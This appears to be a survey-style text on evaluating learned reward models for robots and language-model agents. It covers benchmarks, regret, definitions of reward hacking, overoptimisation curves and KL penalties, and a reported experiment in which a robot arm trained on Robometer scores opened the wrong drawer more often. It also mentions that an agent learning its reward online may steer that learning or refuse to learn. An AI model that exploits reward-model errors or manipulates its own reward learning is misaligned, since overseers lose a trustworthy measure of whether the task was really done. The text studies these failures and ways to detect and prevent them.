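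| Objects | Use chests and handles that appear in no training video |
| Task | Leave all examples of closing drawers out of the training data, then score attempts at closing one |
| Camera view | Score one attempt as seen by two different cameras |
| Robot | Leave out all videos of one robot, then score it on familiar tasks |
| Behaviour | Score the natural failures of a policy that supplied no training data |

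A test that changes several conditions at once can reveal a failure but not its cause. A new robot usually comes with a new room and a new camera position, so a wrong score on its videos may have little to do with the robot. In their survey of progress rewards, Zhang and colleagues warn that goal images can be sensitive to the robot, the room, the camera position and the look of the objects.

### New wording and new tasks

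In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) tested new wording and new tasks separately. Their model takes two camera images and an instruction. Existing vision and language networks turn these into lists of numbers, and only a small network on top is trained. They trained it on pairs of moments from 24 simulated tasks, using a hand-written reward to label which moment was better. The data included random movements as well as expert ones, so it contained plenty of unsuccessful behaviour.

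Rewording the instructions lowered the share of pairs the reward model ranked correctly by only 0.002. This was an easy test, because the training data already had several phrasings of each instruction.

The new task was much harder for the model, which had trained on opening a drawer but not on closing one. Its accuracy was 0.93 for opening and 0.51 for closing, where guessing would give 0.5. Krack and colleagues explain that the hand-written reward for closing is almost always zero during random movement, while their model's scores keep varying. This explains a lower rank correlation better than it explains the lower accuracy, because their accuracy measure leaves out pairs with nearly equal rewards. On expert attempts alone, the rank correlation fell less, from 0.94 to 0.72, so some of what the model had learned carried over.

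They also trained the model on a simulated arm picking up a cube and then ran it on recordings of a real arm. The scores looked plausible, but there were no correct scores to compare them with. In another experiment, agents used the model's score as a shaping potential and learned most of eight tasks from scratch. All eight were among the model's training tasks, so the experiment shows that the scores are useful but doesn't test whether they generalise.

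### New objects

Another approach keeps the learned reward unchanged and describes the new scene in familiar terms. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) does this with a language model. Suppose someone shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush and a sketchbook for an art class. The language model compares these demonstrations with other behaviour in the same scenes and infers an intent, such as "pack art supplies". If the robot later finds modelling clay, *GIFT* uses the language model to check whether clay serves that intent. If it does, *GIFT* treats the clay as a paintbrush and applies the old reward. Otherwise, it treats the clay as a distraction.

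Simpler measures of similarity make predictable mistakes here. A dish scrubber looks more like a paintbrush than clay does, and the word "toothbrush" is closer to "paintbrush" than "clay" is.

Amin and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, measuring how often it picked the better of two attempts. It beat the next best method by about 20% on packing a bag and storing things in a drawer, and by about 7% on carrying a mug and sweeping up near a spill. One of the methods it beat used the same language model without the inferred intent, which suggests that the intent itself helps. On a real robot arm, the method favoured the right objects in two tasks.

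The method needs a list of the objects in the scene, so these tests left out the mistakes a camera system would make in recognising them. The inferred intent can also be wrong. A paintbrush and a sketchbook fit "pack art supplies", but a paintbrush alone also fits "pack painting supplies", which would exclude the clay. The brass handle on the middle drawer is ambiguous in the same way. Common sense will often resolve the ambiguity correctly, but Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet abstain when it is uncertain. They prove that the error is small if the reward changes little between scenes that the language model rates as similar, but the main uncertainty is whether this condition holds.

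### Agreement with people's rankings

Most real tasks have no correct reward to compare a model with, but people can still say which of two attempts is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such judgments into a measure called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of attempts, and the reward function ranks the same pairs by their returns. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula as

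(P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs they rank the same way and Q the number they rank in opposite ways. X counts the pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y those that only the person ties. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Suppose a person has a preference in each of ten pairs of drawer videos. If the reward function agrees on seven, disagrees on two and ties one, the coefficient is 5/√(10 × 9), or 0.53.

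Muslimani and colleagues show that potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged. They also asked 11 practitioners to choose between reward functions. The practitioners' success rate at choosing ones that produced good policies was 41% higher when they saw the coefficient. The study was small, but it suggests that agreement on rankings gives some indication of how good the resulting policy will be.

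A method whose learned reward closely matches the hand-written one on one task may match it poorly on another. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used the coefficient to compare learned rewards with hand-written ones on three simulated movement tasks. PEBBLE, an established method, scored 0.88 on making a cheetah run but only 0.35 on making a humanoid stand. The comparison used attempts from training, so it doesn't show how the rewards would rank unfamiliar behaviour.

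Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three robot reward models with people's ratings of real attempts from RoboArena. For picking up and placing objects, the models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs of attempts in the same order as people did. For using tools, agreement fell to 52% to 62%. If there are no ties, Kendall's rank correlation is twice the accuracy minus 1, so these figures correspond to about 0.44 to 0.54 for placing objects and 0.04 to 0.24 for using tools.

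The models often rewarded visible progress without penalizing mistakes. In one video, a robot had to pour nuts onto a plate and spilled some beside it, but two of the three models kept raising their scores. In another, the instruction was to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high scores.

Tian and colleagues ranked the attempts by adding up the scores for every frame, which may explain part of the measured disagreement. If progress rises evenly to 1, the total is 5.5 over 10 frames and 10.5 over 20, so a slower attempt can rank higher just because it has more frames.

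### RRM-Bench-1K

The survey by Liang and colleagues includes a more detailed test of unfamiliar behaviour, called RRM-Bench-1K. It contains 1,117 videos of five kinds of real robot doing 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so nobody staged the failures. Annotators marked when a robot completed part of a task, failed at it or undid it. A program then used these marks to calculate the correct score over time, which falls if the robot loses progress.

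The benchmark has four groups of videos in which the usual signs of success are misleading.

| Contrast | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The robot wipes the table, but the stain remains | Score it below an attempt that removes the stain |
| Wrong object or destination | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket | Score it below an attempt that uses the right one |
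| Achievement later lost | The robot shelves a book and then knocks over the shelf | Lower the score when the shelf falls |
| Decisive view missing | The robot puts an object down outside the camera's view | Report that the view is insufficient |

Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose vision-language models, and one model that chooses between fixed answers.

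Value-order correlation, a common test of reward models, measures the correlation between a model's scores and elapsed time in videos of successful attempts. Liang and colleagues ran the test on a control that reads only the elapsed time. The control got a perfect correlation of 1.000, higher than any of the real models.

They tested for setbacks by sampling the videos once a second and checking whether each model's score moved in the right direction when the correct score changed. About one in ten of those changes was a drop in the correct score. The F1 score for setbacks combines precision (the share of predicted drops that were real) with recall (the share of real drops that the model predicted), and a perfect F1 score is 1. The table also gives the rank correlation between the models' final scores and how much of the task the robot had completed. All the models saw a single camera view.

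| Evaluator | Value-order correlation | Ranking of final results | Setback F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the best F1 score for detecting setbacks from a single view, at 0.366. About 74% of the setbacks it predicted were real, but it detected only 24% of all setbacks. RoboReward's score stayed the same through 73% of the changes, partly because its five grades, meant for finished episodes, are too coarse to reflect most of them.

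The general-purpose models detected some setbacks much better than others. They were more likely to lower their scores after a robot dropped something than at other times, but hardly more likely to after it put an object in the wrong place. Unlike a drop, a wrong placement looks like progress to a model that doesn't check the instruction. In one video, Claude Opus 5.5 raised its score to full completion as the robot put a product in the wrong basket.

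Models responded more often when a robot lost progress it had already made. Robometer detected 55% of these setbacks and RoboReward detected none, but the setbacks came from only seven attempts, so the percentages are uncertain. In one video, a robot knocked over a bookshelf. Scores from five of the nine models shown dropped to nearly zero, while scores from two ended higher than before.

The benchmark scores also depend on how researchers prompt the model. The general-purpose models caught more setbacks when comparing two neighbouring frames, but raised fewer false alarms when given the whole video. The scores also combine results from the five kinds of robot, so they don't show how much accuracy a model loses on a robot that wasn't in its training data.

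### Choosing between finished attempts

Models that miss most setbacks can still be good at identifying successful attempts, because this takes only one score per video. If a drawer slides shut halfway through the video but ends up open, a model that misses the slide can still give the right final score. Giving feedback during training is harder, because every missed setback produces a wrong reward.

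Liang and colleagues looked at 28 tasks in which some attempts got further than others. The attempt that GPT-6.1 Sol gave the highest final score was the most complete one 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. When they ranked all the attempts and kept the top tenth, 100% of those chosen with Robometer and 93% of those chosen with RoboReward were complete successes, compared with 47% for a random selection. These models are therefore already useful for choosing which recordings to keep as training data.

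Other models would be risky even for this purpose. Liang and colleagues measured false credit on 34 failed attempts from the groups with ineffective motion and wrong objects or destinations, counting how many received a final score at least as high as the median for complete successes at the same task. Flora-Rewarder gave false credit to 3% of the attempts, GPT-6.1 Sol to 6% and Robometer to 9%, but VLAC-Cut did so for 50% and VLAC-8B for 72%. The 3% is a single attempt, but the gap between the best and worst models is too large to be chance. VLAC-Cut was the best specialised model at detecting setbacks with one camera, so skill at detecting setbacks doesn't reliably predict skill at avoiding false credit.

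### Larger models and real failures

Making a specialised model larger has barely changed its setback F1 so far. RynnValue scored 0.235 with 4 billion parameters and 0.236 with 8 billion, while VLAC scored 0.171 with 2 billion and 0.169 with 8 billion. Two other pairs of models showed similarly small differences. These comparisons cover at most a fourfold increase in size, so they don't rule out gains from much larger models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored far higher than the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 (0.354 compared with 0.122), but the two may differ in more than size.

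Tian and colleagues blame the training data, which contains few real failures. They tested this by adding examples of failures to the prompt of GVL, a method that uses a general-purpose model to score a video. They did not retrain the model. Written descriptions of failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as placing and pushing objects. Accuracy on harder tasks such as pouring and using tools improved by about 10%, but only when the examples also included a score for each frame.

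To get those scores, Tian and colleagues had the model score a pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that ranked the pair as a person had. This method gets detailed feedback from a single human judgment. However, the examples showed failures at the same tasks as the test, so the experiment is good evidence that a model can learn what failure looks like in a particular task, but much weaker evidence that it would recognise failure in a new one.

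One objection is that reward models lack information about touch and force, but Tian and colleagues reply that people can judge these videos without it. Another is that a model could estimate its own uncertainty, which would take less work than collecting failures. They reply that a model trained only on successes has no data on how often it mistakes a failure for a success. Both replies seem right for the spilled nuts, which anyone can see, but a camera may not show whether a grip is too tight.

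VLAC-Cut was trained on videos that included failures, setbacks and recoveries, and it scored highest of the specialised models on setbacks. Even so, it caught only 15% of the cases in which a robot lost something it had achieved, and it had the high rate of false credit described above. Its size and design differ from those of the other models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on failures.

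### When the camera misses the important part

More than a third of the videos in RRM-Bench-1K don't show everything needed to judge the task. Liang and colleagues tested 26 evaluators on 347 of these videos and on a better view of each attempt. The poorer view lowered accuracy for 24 of the evaluators.

Extra cameras helped models that have a separate input for each one. Four versions of Robo-Dopamine improved, and they did better with a poor main view and two other cameras than with one good view alone. Part of the gain may come from an unfair baseline, because the single-camera test fed the same picture to all three inputs. On a subset of the videos, GPT-6.1 Sol's setback F1 when comparing neighbouring frames also rose, from 0.348 with one camera to 0.514 with three. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views as tiles in one image, did not improve. Swapping the main camera often changed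 a model's judgment of the same moment.

The best response when no camera shows the result is to abstain, but none of the 27 evaluators could do this as Liang and colleagues ran them. In 22 videos that showed nothing of the task, six of the seven general-purpose models reported progress in most comparisons of neighbouring frames. The prompt allowed only "closer" or "further" as answers, which makes this result weaker evidence against the models. When the same models scored whole videos and could repeat a score, they kept their scores almost constant. That is reasonable when nothing of the task is visible, but the benchmark counted it as an error because the task was advancing out of view.

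A few reward models have features that could support abstention. ProgressLM can label a question unanswerable, but it does so when a video doesn't match the reference demonstration, which is a different problem from a blocked view. Rewarding DINO can estimate the probability that one moment is better than another, and after calibration the average error of these estimates was at most 4.3 percentage points. Krack and colleagues measured this on tasks the model had trained on, so a confident estimate on an unfamiliar task could still be wrong.

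## What happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect reward model

Benchmarks like RRM-Bench-1K test a reward model on recordings of robots that never trained on its scores. Training on the scores shifts a robot's behaviour towards whatever the model scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. A reward model is robust if a policy trained against it still does the real task well. A model can be accurate on held-out recordings without being robust.

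### Accuracy and regret

*Regret* is the true reward lost by training a policy on an imperfect reward model. Suppose a policy's average true reward starts at 0.2, and training on the true reward would raise it to 0.8. If training on the reward model raises it only to 0.5, the policy misses half of the possible gain.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used this fraction to test whether accuracy predicts regret. They trained ten reward models for a chatbot on data with different shares of the labels flipped. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect versions of it. The rank correlation between accuracy and the fraction was 0.75 when they used the reward model only to pick the best of several responses, and 0.61 when they used it to train the policy with PPO.

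Wen and colleagues describe a reward model's accuracy as only weakly related to the quality of the resulting policy. That seems too harsh, and the correlation of 0.83 reported for RoboReward also suggests a stronger relationship. But reward models with similar accuracy still produced policies of quite different quality. With PPO, accuracy at telling the best responses from middling ones was the better predictor of policy quality, probably because the policy soon stops producing poor responses.

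Low prediction error does not guarantee low regret, according to a 2025 result by Fluri and colleagues cited in *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). In an invented example, an untrained robot arm makes 1,000 kinds of attempt equally often, and a reward model scores them all correctly except for one kind of failure, which gets 1 instead of 0. The average error is only 0.001. But if no success scores above 0.9, the policy that maximises the score fails in that one way every time.

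A reward model's accuracy is also a poor predictor of how fast a policy will learn from it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two levels of accuracy, there are reward models at those levels from which a policy learns at very different speeds. The slower one gives nearly the same score to everything the starting policy does, so the policy gets little guidance even if the scores are in the right order.

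### When a proxy can be hacked

A proxy is a reward used to train a policy in place of the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *hackable* if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Training could then raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. It may score two policies equally when the owner prefers one, but it never reverses the owner's preference.

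This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time and nothing else earns 0.5 from the second proxy, while always cleaning the kitchen earns 0, even though the owner values them at 0.5 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if every random policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The same is true when considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible. But with a finite list of policies, there is always a useful proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward.

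By this standard almost every learned reward is hackable, but Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked. Their definition counts any pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders, including policies that training would never reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical test. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs if the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict.

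### Overoptimisation curves

The standard account of what happens during training comes from research on language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the policies' outputs with the gold model.

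The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. The gold score followed

R = d(α − βd) for picking the best of n responses, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to each setup. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, picking the best of n reaches its highest gold score, 1.25, at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. Beyond that, a larger n makes the chosen response worse. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula on up to 1,000 responses and then confirmed its prediction for 60,000.

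Larger reward models and more training data raised the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxy reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but did not overoptimise more, which is some evidence that more capable policies do not always exploit a reward model more.

The gold score would not fall if true quality and the proxy's error were independent and normally distributed. If they also had the same variance, a response that scored 2 points above average on the proxy would have an expected true quality 1 point above average, so higher-scoring responses would still tend to be better. For the gold score to fall, the errors must have some other distribution or be linked to what the policy does.

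*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results for these methods, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the gold score.

### What a KL penalty does

The usual protection against overoptimisation is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Let p₀(x) be the starting policy's probability of a behaviour x, p(x) the new probability and r(x) the reward. Training maximises

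Σ p(x)r(x) − β Σ p(x) log(p(x)/p₀(x)),

where a larger β (unrelated to the β in Gao's curves) means a stronger penalty. To find the best p, define

q(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log(q(x)/p₀(x)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels p₀ and leaves

β log Z − β D(p‖q).

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the KL divergence in the second is never negative and is 0 only when p = q. The best policy is therefore q:

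new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β).

This is often called an exponential tilt. It multiplies the probability of each behaviour by a factor that depends only on its score, so a behaviour given a high score by mistake gets the same boost as one that deserves that score.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses. A policy that produces them in 1% of responses gains at least about 10 in average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses gains just as much, with a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats. The policy can therefore get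 a very high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy, without becoming more useful. If the errors followed a standard normal distribution, producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. They doubt that the errors are independent in practice. They tested two reward models for chatbots, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. The highest-scoring text that an automated search found was so unlikely that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Their theorem on heavy-tailed errors proves only that bad policies exist, and they think ordinary training would probably not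 end up at one.

A reward with an upper limit rules out this kind of failure. For example, Robometer's estimated probability of success can't exceed 1. But a bounded reward can still reinforce the wrong behaviour.

### Three outcomes for one drawer

Suppose a robot arm told to open the middle drawer succeeds 17% of the time, opens the wrong drawer 14% of the time and fails in some other way, usually by achieving very little, 69% of the time. A reward model scores these outcomes 0.60, 0.58 and 0.10. With β = 0.5, the tilt multiplies their shares by exp(1.2) = 3.32, exp(1.16) = 3.19 and exp(0.2) = 1.22. This gives 0.564, 0.447 and 0.843, and dividing each by their total, 1.854, gives new shares of 30.4%, 24.1% and 45.5%.

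Success and opening the wrong drawer both become more common, although the reward model scores success higher. Under a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the policy's current average, which here is 0.25. Opening the wrong drawer meets this condition because it scores better than fumbling.

The table weakens the penalty further and shows what would happen if the model's scores for success and the wrong drawer were swapped.

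| Penalty β | Success | Wrong drawer | Success, scores swapped | Wrong drawer, scores swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 17% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 24% | 29% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 40% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.02 | 77% | 23% | 31% | 69% |

At β = 0.5, swapping the top two scores hardly matters, and the success rate clearly improves in both cases. At β = 0.02, the result depends on the order of those two scores. When they are swapped, the success rate has by then risen and fallen, as in Gao's curves.

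### CriticHack

Luo and colleagues published an experiment in October 2026 that closely matches this example. They fine-tuned a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. At the end of each attempt, Robometer estimated the probability that the arm had succeeded, and this estimate was the reward. Each training run used 5,040 attempts.

The researchers measured outcomes from the simulator's record of the drawers, which the reward model never saw. An attempt succeeded if the arm opened the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. It counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the arm fell short of this and pulled the upper drawer out by more than 20 mm. As a control, they trained the same starting policy in the same way, but used the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward.

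| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Measured opening of the middle drawer | 31.1% | 15.7% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% |

Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9, and both rose in all five training runs. The control, which differed only in its reward, raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures about the same. This is strong evidence that Robometer's scores caused the increase in wrong-drawer failures. Three more runs with each reward gave a similar result. RoboReward had the same effect, and so did Robometer's published training recipe, which rewards progress at every step and stops when the model detects success.

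Whether the arm improved depends on how bad it is to open the wrong drawer. If each wrong drawer cancels out one success, the net score goes from 3.1 points to 2.4 under Robometer (no clear change) and to 15.4 under the control. By the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, training on Robometer is therefore reward hacking only if each wrong drawer cancels out at least about one success.

The effect also appeared on a real arm. Luo and colleagues ran the policies without further training, with 120 trials for each condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the policies trained on the measured opening in 10.0%, and those trained on Robometer in 24.2%. The size of the 14.2-point gap between the two trained conditions is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points. Success rose from 10.8% for the starting policy to 20.0% after training on the measured opening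 and 17.5% after training on Robometer.

A standard accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Given a random success and a random failure by the starting policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. But only 17% of the failures involved the wrong drawer. When the comparison was limited to those failures, Robometer scored the success higher 54% of the time, close to guessing.

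Robometer's scores seem to have reflected whether the arm was doing the right kind of task, but not whether it was opening the right drawer. Its scores for the same videos fell almost to zero when Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to "pick up the cup". But when they changed it to "open the top drawer", videos of the arm opening the middle drawer still scored higher than videos of it opening the top one.

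Other experiments kept the movement network fixed and trained only the choice among 24 patterns of random noise that steer it, which let the policy concentrate on whatever scored highest. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54, much like the bottom row of the earlier table with the scores swapped.

### Predictions made before training

The tilt needs only the starting policy's attempts and their scores, so it can predict the effect of training before it starts. Luo and colleagues tested this on a second simulated task, in which the arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a decoy cube alone.

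The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so it stacked the decoy in place of the target. The prediction therefore depended on which of these two outcomes scored higher, not on the average score of all attempts. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores when the cube came from the second position, whether it was the target or the decoy. The researchers fixed their predictions for three arrangements in advance.

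| Position of the target | Decoy | Prediction for wrong stacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nearly red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Nearly red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | Nearly red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were correct, and training on true success removed the wrong stacks in every arrangement. The first two rows are hard to explain by saying Robometer is simply a bad model, because the only difference between them is that the cubes changed places.

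The third row shows how much the method depends on understanding the policy. Applying the tilt separately to each decoy colour would have wrongly predicted a shift towards the decoy when it was nearly red. The correct prediction came from assuming that the policy makes the same choice of position for both colours, so the much higher reward the model gave the target than the blue decoy would also affect the choice when the decoy was nearly red.

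Luo and colleagues turn this into a check that an engineer can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy once and label the outcome of each attempt.
2. Score every attempt with the reward model.
3. Reject the reward if the wrong behaviour scores higher, on average, than the behaviour it could replace.

The check gave the right answer in all nine studies, and in seven of them the prediction was made before training. It needed at most 512 labelled attempts, about a tenth of the number in one training run. It predicts the direction of a change better than its size. With the tilt set to match the reward gained in training, it predicted a 7.2-point increase in wrong-drawer failures under Robometer, and the actual increase over all eight runs was 10.2 points. For a reward based on a success classifier, it predicted that the arm's success rate would rise by 33 points, but the rate rose by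 16.

The check also requires an engineer to know which failure to look for, and the starting policy must already produce that failure. It would not reveal a trick that the arm learns only during training.

### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues also removed the effect without labelling anything. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction does not name back where it started, rendered the pictures again and scored them with the same Robometer model. If the arm had opened the upper drawer, that drawer was shut in the new pictures, so nothing in them looked like progress. The average score of a wrong-drawer failure fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while successes stayed at about 0.6.

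Training on this re-rendered reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, almost the same as the control. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, wrong stacks fell to 0 and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the new policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on the original Robometer reward.

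Rendering the pictures again without moving anything back did not help, so the reset caused the improvement. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm, reduced success from 17% to 5%. Nearly all successful attempts also nudged another drawer.

The method needs a simulator that can move objects back, although the trained policy can run on a real robot. It also assumes that the instruction names everything the robot is supposed to move, but an instruction like "tidy the room" doesn't. The method removes credit for disturbing other objects but doesn't add a penalty. If the arm knocked over a cup that the instruction didn't mention, the cup would be standing again in the pictures that Robometer scores.

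### Other remedies

*Early stopping* works when true performance has a peak and someone can measure it. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. On the drawer task there was no good place to stop, because success and wrong-drawer failures rose together. From a second starting policy, success was up by 1.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 0.7 a quarter of the way through training, and the increases were 8.4 and 3.8 by the end.

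*Ensembles* combine several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. The evidence that this helps is mixed. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) averaged reward models from successive rounds of training a small language model and found no significant gain over using the latest one. Using the lowest score in the ensemble worked better when the reward models were larger. Neither averaging nor taking the lowest score can correct a mistake that all the models share. For example, Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures at 0.61 against its own average of 0.32, and RoboReward scored them at 0.95 against its average of 0.79. The mean of the two models would therefore fail the check too, at 0.78 against 0.56.

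*Retraining the reward model* on the policy's own behaviour has better support. Wolf and colleagues ran the whole process for four rounds, collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's responses in each. A larger reward model again stood in for people. Pushing the policy far from its starting point made its true score negative after one round, but the score stayed positive after four. Keeping the comparisons from every round and restarting the policy from its original state each time worked best. Policies that continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover. The gains faded after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

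The drawer experiments support the same idea. Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier on 384 labelled attempts, most of them by policies from earlier in the project. Using this classifier as the reward for training from the second starting policy raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. However, the classifier works for only one task, so it lacks the main advantage of a general reward model.

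Retraining the reward model carries a further risk if the agent can anticipate it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) show in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that an agent that learns its reward while maximising it may steer the learning towards a reward that is easier to earn, or refuse to learn. A policy trained against a reward model that stays fixed between retraining rounds has less opportunity to do this.

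Using a reward model only to select among finished attempts exploits its mistakes less than training a policy against it. The survey by Liang and colleagues concludes that the harder a policy is optimised against a reward model, the more accurate the model must be. Choosing the best of 16 attempts moves a policy by only 1.8 nats of KL divergence.

Robometer selected attempts very well on RRM-Bench-1K but badly on the drawer task. Luo and colleagues ranked 20,992 attempts from the second starting policy and the policies trained from it. In 17% of these attempts, the policy failed by opening the wrong drawer. These failures made up 13 of Robometer's top 16 attempts and 156 of its top 256. Selection is therefore safer than training only if the model ranks the best-looking failures below the successes, which an engineer can check by watching a few of the highest-scoring videos.

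## Reward models for language-model agents

Language-model agents now control web browsers, write and run code, and use other software. At each step, the agent reads the screen or a program's output, writes its reasoning and picks an action. The record of these steps is its trajectory. Training often gives one reward at the end of the trajectory, so training depends on judging correctly whether the agent did what the user asked.

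Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest refundable flight from Seattle to Boston on 3 June. The agent might book a cheaper ticket that isn't refundable, or leave the right ticket in the basket and report it as booked. It might book the right ticket but add unrequested travel insurance, or reach a login page and have no password.

### Checking the result with a program

A verifiable reward comes from a program that inspects the result, for example by running tests on code. In *OpenComputer* (2026), the program checks the state of the software after the agent stops, and the reward is the fraction of checks that pass.

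The ticket might have five checks: a booking exists, the route is right, the date is right, the fare is refundable, and it costs no more than the cheapest refundable fare. The non-refundable ticket passes four and earns 0.8. If most attempts end with no booking and earn 0, training will make non-refundable tickets more common, much as training on Robometer made an arm open the wrong drawer more often. Giving reward only when all five checks pass would prevent this but would give the agent less guidance. The ticket with unwanted insurance earns 1 under either rule, unless there is also a check for extras.

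Programs also mark successful work as failed. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared experts' verdicts on 1,302 trajectories of web agents with the results of the official checks. The experts agreed with 83.8% of the successes the checks reported, but the checks recognised only 55.9% of the successes the experts found. One check required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that contained it. Such errors can change which agent looks better. On one benchmark, experts put GPT-4o's success rate at 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL's at 33.3%, while the checks put them at 25.6% and 29.5%.

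Someone has to write checks for every task, and the checks need access to the result. An airline, for example, is unlikely to give an outside training program access to its database.

### Scores learned from preferences

The usual reward model for a chatbot learns from people's choices between pairs of responses, using the Bradley–Terry model described earlier, and gives each response a single score. In the ticket example, it could score the agent's closing message, but "Your refundable ticket is booked" would probably score well whether or not it was true.

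*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested models of this kind on 1,865 prompts, most of them written by real users. For most prompts, the model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best model in 2025 scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". That weakness matters in the ticket example, where the correct judgment depends on the word "refundable".

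Whether a reward model with a higher benchmark score gives a better agent depends on how the engineer uses it. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. They also trained policies with PPO on 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a policy trained directly on the same preferences, without a reward model, averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that also averaged about 60.

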